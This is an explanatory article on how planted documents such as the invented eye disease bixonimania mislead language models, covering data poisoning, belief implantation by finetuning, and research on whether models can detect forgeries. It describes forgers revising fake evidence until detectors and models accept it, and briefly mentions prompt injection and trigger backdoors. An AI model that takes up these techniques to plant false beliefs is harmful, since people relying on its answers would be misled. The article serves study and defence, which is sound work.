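# Deception in source material: how planted evidence misleads AI models, and whether they can detect it

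## What deception in source material is and how it reaches a model

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from documents, and many also look up documents while answering. Some of these documents are planted, meaning that someone wrote or altered them to make readers believe something false. Examples include fake studies, forged records, and testimonials from invented customers. A model that repeats a false claim from a planted document spreads it to people who have never seen the document and have little means of tracing the claim back to it.

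### An invented eye disease

The case of bixonimania, an eye disease that does not exist, makes it unusually easy to follow the path from a planted document to a chatbot's answer. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented the disease to see whether language models would filter out misinformation, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's April 2026 feature in *Nature*. The supposed symptoms were sore eyes and pinkish eyelids, and the supposed cause was blue light from screens. The name was also a clue, because no eye disease would end in "mania", a psychiatric term, as Osmanovic Thunström pointed out in remarks that Kleine Zeitung's *Wie eine Forscherin ChatGPT Bixonimanie als neue Krankheit verkaufte* repeats.

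The team began with two posts on the blogging site Medium, published on 15 March 2024 according to Slovenske novice's *Saj ni res, pa je*. Two preprints (studies that researchers put online before peer review) followed. One, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 26 April under the names Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. The lead author's full name translates roughly as "lying loser", and his university, Asteria Horizon, does not exist. The paper describes software that diagnoses the disease from photographs of eyelids with 92 percent accuracy, but it also contains the words "this entire paper is made up". The acknowledgments thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise.

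*Bixonimania* (2024), which the team posted on 6 May, is more sober. It describes a randomized trial of blue light, with significance levels and tables. It still has joke funders and "Fifty made-up individuals" among its participants, but it lacks the other paper's blanket admission and thanks to Starfleet. Press accounts tend to conflate the two papers, but the difference matters for what came later.

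Within weeks, chatbots were describing bixonimania as a real disease. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". By 13 April 2024 Google's Gemini was attributing it to excessive blue light and advising people to see an ophthalmologist, and on 27 April the answer engine Perplexity gave a prevalence of one in 90,000, according to Slovenske novice. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted the diagnosis. Some of these answers were replies to direct questions about bixonimania, but others, Smithsonian magazine notes, came when people asked only about discolored eyelids and blue light. The unprompted answers are stronger evidence that the planted material reached the models. A model asked about bixonimania by name may simply accept that the disease exists, but a model that introduces the name itself must have got it from a source, and no source used the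 word before March 2024.

The disease then entered the medical literature. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, examined 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles around the eyes, at a hospital in India. Their article, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* in November 2024, describes bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". For bixonimania, it cites only the second preprint, which did not include the sentence "this entire paper is made up" but did contain many other warnings.

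*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), appears under the names of Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, who it says disagree with the decision. It attributes the retraction to three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. Anirban Mahapatra writes in his Hindustan Times column, *Scientifically Speaking*, that the journal acted only after *Nature* contacted it. The preprint server withdrew the trial paper on 10 April 2026, after almost two years online. The page that replaced it, *Withdrawn*, under the names Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), cites "fabricated and non-authentic content".

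About a month after the *Nature* feature, Mahapatra asked ChatGPT about bixonimania, and it replied that the word might be a misspelling or a joke. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* describes a similar check, in which Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT didn't mention the disease when a reporter asked about sore eyes or dark circles, and said it wasn't real when the reporter named it. These answers are an improvement, but they are weak evidence that the models can spot fakes, because prominent articles explaining the hoax were online by then and the models could have repeated them.

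### Two routes into a model

A language model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets most of them. Software feeds the model text from a huge corpus, much of it from the web, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the one that actually followed. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of words.

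Nothing in that formula refers to truth. If the corpus contains the sentence "Bixonimania is caused by blue light", training raises the probability of "light" after "blue" exactly as it would for a sentence about a real disease. Any protection has to come from other texts that pull the weights in another direction, or from the people who choose the corpus. Mahapatra writes that those people rely on automated filters and on a broad assumption that academic writing is more reliable than the average web page, and that preprint servers benefit from this assumption although nobody has reviewed what is on them.

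Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. A company might finetune a model on sample conversations so that it answers politely, or on clinical guidelines for use in a hospital. Finetuning works much like pretraining, but because the set is small, a single bad document usually affects the model more.

Retrieval adds text to a model's input without changing its weights. When a user asks a question, software searches a database or the web and gives the model passages from the top-ranked results along with the question. The model then writes its answer as a continuation of this text. A planted document that ranks well can affect answers as soon as a search engine lists it, and it stops affecting them once it drops out of the results. A document that has shaped the weights keeps affecting answers after its author deletes it, until someone retrains or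 corrects the model.

A falsehood can therefore affect a model's output through its training or through the text in its context. Poisoning means placing material in a training corpus or retrieval database to change a model's output.

Osmanovic Thunström got the idea for bixonimania while teaching students where training data comes from, but the dates suggest that the earliest answers about it came from retrieval. Gemini was describing the disease 29 days after the first blog posts and two days before the team submitted a preprint. A company normally needs months to assemble a corpus, train a model on it and release the result. Perplexity gave a prevalence of one in 90,000 a day after the preprint containing that figure appeared. The figure may have come from one of the Medium posts, which had asked how many people suffer from bixonimania, but that would still have left too little time for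 pretraining. The answers ChatGPT gave in 2025 could have come from either training or retrieval.

Retrieval also explains why such a crude fake worked. Bixonimania was a data void, a topic with so few reliable documents that planted ones dominate the search results. Anyone who searched for the word in April 2024 found only the hoax.

### Layered deception: a case file

A lone false claim is a weak deception, since a reader who wants support for it will find none. A layered deception supplies the support. It is a false claim backed by further false material: fabricated evidence, apparent corroboration and an invented source. Suppose that someone wants the public to believe that a gate at a dam, here the imaginary Tarnholt Dam, jammed open on 4 March 2019 and that the operator covered it up. No gate jammed. The file contains five documents:

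- A news article reports the failure and the cover-up.
- A page from the dam's maintenance log shows gate 3 stuck open for six hours. A forger typed it.
- An engineering newsletter tells the story again two weeks later. Its writer took everything from the article.
- Dr. Maren Solvik of the Nordic Institute for Dam Safety explains in an interview why gates of this type jam. Neither she nor the institute exists.
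- An official table shows that the reservoir fell by two meters during March. The table is genuine. The operator had lowered the water for a planned inspection.

The Tarnholt documents agree on the date, the gate and the cause. This is coherent error, which is falsehood that follows one consistent rule or story. Any large set of documents also contains unrelated mistakes, but those contradict one another, so a reader can detect them by comparing documents. Because the Tarnholt documents agree, a reader who checks each against the others will become more convinced of the false story.

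A careful reader has to test these documents against something the forger did not control. For the news article, the reader can ask who saw the failure and whether the safety regulator has any record of it. If the gate was open for six hours, as the log page records, the water had to pass the river gauge downstream and would appear in the gauge's readings for 4 March. Other pages from the same log would also help, since forgers get formats, initials and serial numbers wrong.

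The newsletter's wording and details need to be compared with the article's. If the newsletter contains no fact that the article lacks, and misspells the same village in the same way, it is a copy. Documents that repeat one origin count as less than several witnesses, a problem called source dependence. Suppose the odds of a hidden gate failure are 1 to 100 before anyone reads the file, and an independent report is five times as likely to appear if the failure happened as if it did not. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which raises the probability of a failure to about 56 percent. If the newsletter and the interview both derive from the article, the multiplier is 5, and the probability stays below 5 percent.

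Dr. Solvik's identity is easy to check in principle, because a real engineer has earlier publications, colleagues and an employer with an address. Going by impressions is much less reliable, as a public event at the Cambridge Festival suggested. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* describes how four people presented research to an audience, which then voted on who was deceiving it. One presenter was an actor posing as a climate researcher, and another was a real researcher who had falsified her results. These two received the fewest votes. The event was one evening's entertainment, not a controlled study, but the two deceptions match two separate lies in the Tarnholt file, one about who is speaking and one about what someone found. Checking one does not test the other, and the log would be a forgery even if Dr. Solvik were real.

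Checking the reservoir table makes matters worse, because a reader who finds its figures correct trusts the rest of the file more. The table is a red herring, a clue, true or false, that draws reasoning away from the right answer. To expose it, the reader has to look for another explanation, in the inspection schedule or in daily readings that show the water was already falling on 1 March.

The second bixonimania preprint has the same structure. Its claim rests on a fabricated trial, and the trial rests on a list of nine references. Three of the titles name a made-up disease, and most of those three are dated before it was invented. A reader could have caught much of this without outside records. The paper gives the wavelength of its "blue" light as 500 to 700 nanometers, which is green through red. It sorts participants into Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the Fitzpatrick scale has six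 types, which are numbered. The abstract divides fifty people into two groups, but the table lists fifty in each.

Banchhor and colleagues even reported something like a reservoir table. Screen time rose with the severity of their patients' dark circles, from about three hours in mild cases to more than six and a half in severe ones. A new condition caused by screens would have fitted that finding well.

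Osmanovic Thunström's team left the errors in on purpose, so the case shows how little effort a deception can need, but not how good one can be. An adaptive deceiver, who knows the detection method and revises the material until it passes, would have corrected the wavelengths and the skin types in an afternoon, though fixing the river gauge at Tarnholt would be harder.

### Neighboring problems

The difference between a planted document and an honest error is the writer's intent. The retraction notice does not accuse Banchhor and colleagues of deceit, and their sentence about bixonimania seems to be a mistake they copied from a source. But an honest error can still mislead a model. Their article was more persuasive than the preprint because it repeated the claim without jokes, in a peer-reviewed journal, under the names of real doctors at a real hospital.

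A hallucination is a falsehood that the model produces itself, with no document behind it. Hallucinations and planted documents can both give the user a confident, wrong answer, but the remedies differ. Better sources do not help when a planted document is already among them, and a model that quotes its sources accurately will also repeat what a forged one says.

Prompt injection is text that contains commands for the model. A hotel's web page might contain a hidden line telling any AI system that reads it to recommend the hotel. A planted document would instead contain forged guest reviews, which a filter that looks for commands would miss. A backdoor is a behavior that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when a trigger phrase sets it off. Planted evidence needs no trigger, because its maker wants it to surface whenever anyone asks an ordinary question on the subject. These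 categories can overlap, since one web page can contain both a false report and a command to believe it.

Deception in source material also differs from lying by the model. A model lies, in the usual technical sense, when it asserts something it otherwise treats as false. A model that repeats a planted claim may be reporting its evidence accurately.

### What it means for a model to "believe" a claim

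That last distinction depends on what a model "treats as" true. Researchers often write that a model "believes" a claim, which is shorthand for how the model rates or uses the claim across test questions. The word implies nothing about inner experience, and studies differ in what they measure as belief.

The simplest measure is to ask the model directly whether a gate at Tarnholt jammed in March 2019. Because a model's answers vary between runs, researchers ask many times in many wordings and calculate the share of answers that affirm the claim. Another method offers the true and false versions as options and compares the probabilities the model gives them, often as the logarithm of their ratio. Zero means the two probabilities are equal, and a positive number means the model gives the version in the numerator a higher probability.

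Harder tests don't mention the claim. A researcher might ask the model for a list of dams that need new gates and check whether Tarnholt is on it, much as people who asked about pink eyelids were told about bixonimania. In other tests, researchers tell the model that the story may be false and record whether it changes its answer. Some researchers use a probe, a small statistical classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. Results can differ between these tests. A model may affirm the gate failure in a quiz but ignore it when planning repairs, so a study that ran only the quiz would report a belief that a study of the planning task would miss.

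Any such number also needs a baseline. If a model affirms the planted claim in 30 of 100 trials, the document's effect depends on how often the same model affirms it without the document. For a made-up disease, a good control is a second made-up name that appears in no document. If the model describes that disease too, it is hallucinating, and the planted text explains less of the original error. Press accounts of bixonimania quote individual answers without such a control or an error rate, so they show that models repeated the falsehood but not how often.

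### Four views on catching it

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can reliably detect such material, and how. The most optimistic expect that a model that has read enough text will work out which claims fit together and discount the rest. Skeptics argue that a well-made deception has no detectable flaws in its text, because its maker controls every word. Others would judge a claim by who published it, when, and whether the sources that appear to support it are independent. Still others assume that some falsehoods will always go undetected, and want systems that limit how much any one document can change an answer.

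## The view that models can filter out falsehoods by comparing many texts

True accounts of an event tend to agree because they all describe the same event, while mistaken accounts tend to differ because they have no such common cause. Suppose a hundred documents give the year in which a bridge opened. Forty give the right year, and the other sixty are spread evenly over twenty wrong years, three documents to each. Although most of the documents are wrong, the right year is still the most common answer, so a reader can find it by counting, without knowing anything about bridges or who wrote the documents.

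Computer scientists worked on this idea well before chatbots. *Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web* (2007) posed the problem of finding true facts among websites that contradict one another, for instance about a product's specifications. Nobody has to program this comparison into a language model, because prediction already involves it. A model that has learned the frequencies in the bridge documents gives the right year a probability of 0.4 and each wrong year 0.03. If the software always outputs the most probable answer, the model is right every time, although its sources were right only 40 percent of the time.

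*Transcendence* (2024) describes this as an implicit majority vote over the people whose work a model imitates. The paper proves that the vote takes effect at low temperature, a setting that concentrates a model's output on its most probable options. In its chess experiments, a model trained only on games by players below a certain skill level could outperform them. A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), states that this works "as long as errors are uncorrelated".

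A stronger form of the argument adds that facts constrain each other. A real flood leaves traces in river gauges, weather records and insurance claims, because the same water caused all of them. A model that learns what happened can therefore predict many texts better, which lowers its training penalty on all of them. Scattered errors have no common cause for the model to learn. If a mistake is equally likely to take any of twenty forms, a model can do no better on average than to give each form a probability of one in twenty, for a penalty of about 3 each time. On this account, nobody has to label the true texts, as long as there are many texts and their mistakes are independent.

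Comparing texts does catch errors. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) built a system that uses a language model and retrieval to find conflicting claims for human editors to review. Experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7 percent more inconsistencies with it in the same time. From a random sample, the team estimates that at least 3.3 percent of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. However, a contradiction doesn't show which passage is wrong, and the forged documents in the Tarnholt file contain no contradictions.

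### Truthful and untruthful types of author

Counting how many texts support a claim fails when a falsehood is popular. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that a model could do better because truthful authors share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Working out what type of author wrote a passage helps a model predict the next words, so training should produce some internal representation of the type. The model could then use what it learned about truthful authors in subjects where it has good evidence to judge claims in subjects where it has little.

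They looked for signs of this in Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe that used Alpaca's internal activity from before it answered predicted better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. It scored about 65 percent on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The probe must therefore have detected something in the question, perhaps its style or a false assumption in it.

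Joshi and colleagues then finetuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80 percent of the questions and tested it on the rest, which covered unrelated facts. An automated grader rated 39 percent of its answers truthful before the finetuning and 74 percent after. Finetuning on untruthful answers cut the figure to 10 percent, and finetuning on ordinary quiz and search questions did not improve it. Learning that blood type has no influence on personality teaches a model nothing about climate, so a general shift toward the truthful type of author is a reasonable explanation. The team acknowledges a simpler possible explanation, which is that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, the truthful share rose only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error.

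To find out what the training data must contain for this to work, the team trained small models on arithmetic attributed to invented authors. Each symbol had a true meaning and a false one. For example, a symbol might truly mean addition, so that 3 and 2 give 5, and falsely mean subtraction, so that they give 1. In one corpus, some authors used the true meanings at least 80 percent of the time and others at most 20 percent. Models trained on it predicted true answers from a reliable author even for a symbol the author had never used. In another corpus, the main authors were each right about a different pair of symbols. Models trained on this one predicted false answers from the most truthful author for the new symbol, because the most similar author in the training data had that symbol wrong. Both corpora contained the true answers, but the models could generalize from them only when reliable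 authors resembled one another.

Probes also recovered both the true and the false answer from a model's activity, whichever type of author it was imitating. The inferred type seems to determine which answer the model outputs. A forger could exploit this by copying the features of reliable authors. Joshi and colleagues don't know which features the models used, and they warn that these may be spurious. If formality is one of them, the more sober of the two bixonimania preprints would have looked like the work of a truthful author.

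### How training could produce a signal for truth

Several research groups have found that probes can separate true statements from false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, explain why training to predict text might make this possible. They hypothesize that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

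In their simplest experiment, each training text contains two statements, and each statement pairs a subject with an attribute, such as "the capital of France" with "Paris". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Consider a model that has memorized the facts but ignores the first statement. It has to hedge on the second, giving the correct attribute a probability of about ρ. A model that checks the first statement can be confident after a true one and spread its probability widely after a false one. When there are very many possible attributes, checking lowers the average penalty on the second attribute by

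H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

The saving is largest, about 0.7, when half the texts are true, and falls to about 0.06 when 99 in 100 are. The smaller saving was still enough for a one-layer model to develop a signal separating true from false. With 99% of texts true (ρ = 0.99), the model memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training, and the signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500. The signal also emerged at ρ = 0.999, but not when every text was true.

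The evidence from real text is more limited. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labeled each event. Two events in the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so they show that denials cluster, not necessarily that lies do. The team also tested Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. When two false statements preceded a sentence instead of two true ones, the probability the model gave to the correct ending fell by a factor of about 4.6. Shifting the model's internal activity in the direction that separates true statements from false ones tended to raise that probability again.

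In the toy experiment, however, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject, and the false attributes are random. If many documents repeated the same lie, the false attribute would become the frequent one, and the signal would mark it as true. The result for Llama also suggests that accurate sentences around a false claim make it more credible, much as the genuine reservoir table does for the Tarnholt forgery.

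### Training on right and wrong solutions

Krestnikov (2026) tests the argument from agreement more directly in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems, including arithmetic, factoring, equations and derivatives. In his main corpora, each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing marks which is correct. In some corpora the errors are random. In others they are coherent, meaning that all wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow one false rule. For example, a false rule for multiplication might be a × b = a × (b − 1), which makes 10 × 5 equal 40.

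After training, he gives a model a new problem and calculates how much probability it assigns to each possible solution. His main measure is the share held by the correct one:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(false 1) + … + P(false N)].

The sum includes every false solution that the error-generating program could have produced for that problem. Half the solutions in the corpus are correct, so a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 0.5. A higher score means the model favors the correct solution more than its frequency in the data would predict.

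The more common, pairwise test compares the correct solution with a single false one and records which has the higher probability. This overstates the model's preference for correct solutions whenever errors can take several forms. A model that only reproduces frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 equally among the false ones. With eight false solutions, each gets 0.0625, so the correct solution always has the higher probability, even though the model doesn't favor correct solutions over false ones as a group.

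How strongly models appear to favor the truth depends heavily on the measure. In models with 86 million parameters trained on random errors, the correct solution beat the false one in 87.4 percent of pairs. When Krestnikov compared it only with the error paired with the problem, it received 77.6 percent of the probability. Against all possible errors it received 59.0 percent (±0.8), and a second, independent corpus gave 59.4 percent. The models do favor the truth, but by 9 points above chance rather than the 28 or 37 that the other two measures suggest. On the main corpus, smaller models, from 3.5 to 26 million parameters, showed no preference for the correct solution.

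That last result needs some caution, because the share can also understate a model's preference for the correct version. An imperfect model gives a little probability to every wrong string, and these small amounts add up. Krestnikov shows this with Wikipedia paragraphs in which a name could be replaced in 2,764 ways on average. Models trained on unaltered paragraphs should have scored close to 100 percent, but they scored between 1.7 and 5.6 percent. His mathematical problems have far fewer possible errors, but a weak preference in the small models could still have gone unnoticed.

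Another experiment is more encouraging for the optimists. When random errors outnumbered correct solutions four to one, the correct solution's share in the 86-million-parameter models was 36 percent, compared with the 20 percent expected if the models had only reproduced frequencies. This figure comes from only two training runs, but it fits the bridge example, in which the truth stood out despite being in the minority.

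### When the errors agree

Coherent errors removed the advantage. The correct solution's share was between 43.5 and 48.8 percent at every size Krestnikov tested in his main corpora. The share was slightly below half because shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities and the false solutions were a little shorter on average, not because the models were biased toward falsehood. When the lengths matched, the share was between 46.7 and 49.3 percent.

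The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false solution, so the false answers aren't divided among several alternatives. With equal numbers of true and false solutions, the smallest models favored the correct one in 47 percent of pairs. They followed the majority as the false rule became more common, favoring the correct solution in 28 percent of pairs when the false rule supplied 60 percent of the solutions, and in under 10 percent when it supplied 80 percent. The models did no better on ordinary prose. When Krestnikov consistently replaced names in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, the models favored the original version in between 46 and 49 percent of pairs.

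The training data also affected how accurately the models solved problems themselves. Models with 86 million parameters factored expressions correctly 70 percent of the time when trained on random errors, but only 38 percent when trained on coherent errors. For derivatives, the figures were 80 and 57 percent.

Coherent and random corpora differ in how many false solutions are possible as well as in how predictable they are, so either difference could explain the results. Krestnikov's control keeps the set of scored false solutions the same and changes whether the model can learn which of them goes with which problem. For example, one false rule might apply when the first number is even and another when it is odd. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was about 5 points above the frequency-matching level when the choice was unpredictable and about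 7 points below it when the model could learn the choice. A fairly complicated falsehood can therefore escape filtering, provided it is regular.

This control also calls for caution, because the correct solution still had a higher probability than the particular false one that the rule selected. The two kinds of corpus were not matched in every respect, and Krestnikov cannot explain why the share fell below the frequency-matching level. The models with more than a billion parameters saw less than half of their training data. As an exception to the general pattern, the models filtered out one corruption that followed a single false rule, so consistency alone doesn't guarantee that a falsehood will survive.

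The latest revision of the paper also withdraws several claims from the first version. Krestnikov had originally argued that models favor correct mathematics because one true rule is easier to compress than many unrelated errors. In one of his experiments, the correct solution won 47 percent of pairs when there was one false rule, 78 percent when there were two, chosen at random for each problem, and 88 percent when there were ten. But adding a second rule also divides the false solutions between competing answers, and the improvement disappeared on the summed share. A related experiment on the length of the description a false rule needs had the same outcome. Krestnikov now treats both experiments as negative controls, and compression as a motivation for the work that no measurement supports. Correct solutions still won most pairs when random errors outnumbered them nine to one, but he no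 longer counts this as evidence that models prefer truth.

These withdrawals weaken the stronger form of the argument from agreement, which holds that models favor the truth because it is easier to learn. The simpler form still holds, since the models did give correct solutions extra weight when the errors were scattered. But a deceiver's errors are consistent. If one forger writes all sixty of the wrong documents about the bridge, all sixty will give the same year, which will outnumber the correct one 60 to 40. Outnumbering the truth in a whole corpus may be difficult, but it is much easier in a data void.

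### Whether a lie can fit the rest of the record

Defenders of the optimistic view reply that Krestnikov's false rules were easier to accept than a real lie would be, because nothing else in the corpus contradicted them. A real lie also has to fit records that its author does not control, such as readings from the river gauge below the Tarnholt Dam. A model that has read the gauge data, the regulator's reports and the local newspapers would have grounds to doubt the story even if every document about the gate repeated it.

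One of Krestnikov's own experiments supports them. He added a check to each problem, for example by substituting the solution of an equation back into the equation. A correct solution passes the check, while a false one leaves a remainder that varies with the numbers. With these checks in the training data, the smallest models favored the correct solution in 71 percent of pairs, compared with 47 percent for coherent errors without checks. For models with 86 million parameters, the figures were 61 and 51 percent. Krestnikov did not calculate the summed share for this experiment, and he cautions against concluding that checks help larger models less.

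However, the contradictions have to be irregular to help. In an experiment from an earlier version of the paper, some false predictions came with an observation that refuted them, such as a prediction of 40 items followed by a count of 50. This barely helped. The false multiplication rule always falls short by exactly *a*, so the models could learn the discrepancy as one more rule. Human deceivers do something similar when they explain away contradictory evidence in advance. The Tarnholt article claims that the operator covered up the failure, so a reader who believes it will expect the operator's records to look normal.

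Experiments on small models trained on mathematics cannot establish how often the wider record exposes a real lie. Krestnikov's problems have at most one check each, whereas a claim about a dam can be checked against facts about engineering, weather, law and local politics. A large model has already learned a great deal about all of these. It may also have learned something about how newspapers and forgers write, which it could not learn from equations. But a model with more capacity can also learn more elaborate false patterns, so its size could help the deceiver too.

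In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a model about 800 times the size of Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter ones. They finetuned Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 machine-written documents supporting a single false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They repeated this for 24 claims of varying plausibility. To measure belief, they tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it stood by the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled that for true statements.

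The more a false claim contradicted what the model had already learned, the less firmly training instilled it. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Claims of this kind also produced different internal activity from genuine knowledge. The model defended most of the less blatant falsehoods through several rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions, and it usually failed to spot them in a text it was asked to criticize.

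One of the subtler claims was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the atmosphere. This conflicts with known chemistry, but only a reader who works through the chemistry will notice. Slocum and colleagues also tested six false claims on Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length before answering, and found that the implanted beliefs largely survived the extra reasoning. Defenders of the filtering view can fairly object that the test was one-sided, because none of the 40,000 documents argued for the truth. The model had only its earlier training to set against them, and this partly protected it from believing the inverse cube law.

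## The view that a well-made deception cannot be detected from its text

A detector that reads only the text must give the same verdict on two identical texts. The log page that the Tarnholt forger typed could match, word for word, the page an honest operator would have typed if gate 3 had really jammed. The detector could not then tell the false page from the true one, because they would differ only in what had happened at the dam.

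Skeptics build their case on this point. The odds that an honest author wrote a report, rather than a forger, change on reading it as follows:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | honest author) / P(text | forger).

To measure how strongly a text suggests that it is honest or forged, divide how often honest authors would produce such a text by how often forgers would. This ratio is close to zero for the bixonimania preprint, which thanked Starfleet Academy. As a forger's imitation improves, the ratio approaches 1, and at 1 reading the text does not change the odds that it is forged.

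Forgers can also run detectors themselves. If a detector catches 95 percent of drafts, and each new draft has an independent chance of passing, a forger who tests drafts before publishing needs 20 on average to get one that passes, and readers see only that one. Generating 20 drafts with a language model costs almost nothing.

The skeptics' argument applies to claims that could easily have been true, such as a jammed gate, a sports transfer rumor or a drug's side effect. It doesn't cover blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, because honest people hardly ever assert them.

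### Linguistic signs of lying

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why lies might be worded differently from the truth. Inventing a story takes effort, so liars might write shorter sentences with fewer words of contrast such as "except" and "without". People who remember a real event might mention more sights, sounds and places than people who invent one. Liars might also avoid "I" and "me" to distance themselves from the lie. Programs that look for such patterns have scored well on several collections of honest and deceptive texts.

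Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, suspected that those scores were due more to how researchers had collected the texts than to signs of deception in them. Some collections, for example, took honest reviews from real sources but asked volunteers to write the deceptive ones, so a program could learn to recognize the volunteers' writing instead of deception. To avoid this, the team asked every participant to argue for a given statement and to report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if the participant did not believe the statement. Two later rounds, in German and English, asked about belief both before and after the writing, because arguing for a claim can change a person's mind.

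In all three collections, the usual cues had at most a negligible correlation with deception, and programs that had done well elsewhere, from simple classifiers to large language models, performed close to chance. Some cues correlated weakly with deception in other English collections, but they differed from one collection to the next. Earlier research that Velutharambath and colleagues review is another reason for caution, because liars seem to use fewer first-person pronouns in individualistic cultures and more in collectivistic ones. Honest people writing in a second language also often produce the plain, sparse accounts that detectors associate with lying.

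These results apply only in part to planted documents, because the study defines deception by what the author believes. Someone who thinks the sun orbits the earth but argues that the earth orbits the sun counts as a deceiver, although the argument is correct. The language models called most arguments truthful, and their explanations suggest that they took factual correctness as a sign of sincerity. That was a mistake in this task, but a reader of planted documents mostly needs to know whether a claim is false, and factual knowledge is the right basis for judging that. The study is good evidence that wording reveals little about sincerity, but it did not test whether a model that knows the subject can recognize a falsehood.

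### Evidence revised until it convinces

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a test called MisBelief, which pairs false claims with fabricated evidence. They took 200 news articles in each of eight subject areas and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write three false claims based on each article, 4,800 in all. Easy claims contain blatant errors, medium ones mix accurate and invented details, and hard ones stay close to the article but distort its meaning.

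GPT-4.1 also wrote three short pieces of evidence for each claim. In one role it produced drafts, in another it criticized their authenticity, and in a third it revised them to meet the criticism. The cycle ran for five rounds. Six models, one of them with its reasoning mode both on and off, then rated each claim from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). For the hard claims, the mean ratings were:

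| Model | No evidence | First drafts | One revision | Three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.55 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning on | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning off | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

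The first drafts had little effect and made GPT-5 slightly more skeptical. One revision produced most of the effect, and five revisions raised GPT-5's mean only a little further, to 3.97. The forger got feedback only from GPT-4.1, so text that one model accepted also worked on others.

Revision changed the kind of evidence as well as its polish. The first drafts imitated comments on social media. In one, a commenter responds to a false story that a solar eclipse would disrupt phone networks by saying they expect to be offline that day. After three revisions, the evidence for the same story cited interviews with astronomers on Chile's national broadcaster. The share of pieces that named one of five major news organizations rose from 0.8 to 26.5 percent. Wan and colleagues describe the revised evidence as hard to falsify, but this is true only if the reader has nothing but the text. Someone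 who can search the broadcaster's archives could find out whether the interviews took place.

A model's prior knowledge still made a difference. GPT-5's mean rating of the easy claims rose from 1.19 to 2.86, below the middle of the scale. Among the hard claims, it reached 4.08 for sports but only 3.21 for health. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap to safety training that makes models cautious about medicine. Another possible reason is that models know more about vaccines than about recent matches.

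Corroboration seems to have mattered less than one might expect from the Tarnholt file. A single piece of evidence, revised three times, raised GPT-5's ratings by 85.4 percent, and each further piece added less than the one before.

### Whether the models were wrong to be convinced

A careful person with the same information might have changed their mind too. The instructions asked for a rating "based on the provided evidence", and the models could not look anything up. Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1 to 4 in its favor, and reports of expert interviews accompany true claims ten times as often as false ones. Reading such a report raises the odds to 10 to 4, a probability of about 71 percent. A reader who moves from disbelief to moderate belief on this basis has reasoned correctly, even though the evidence is fake.

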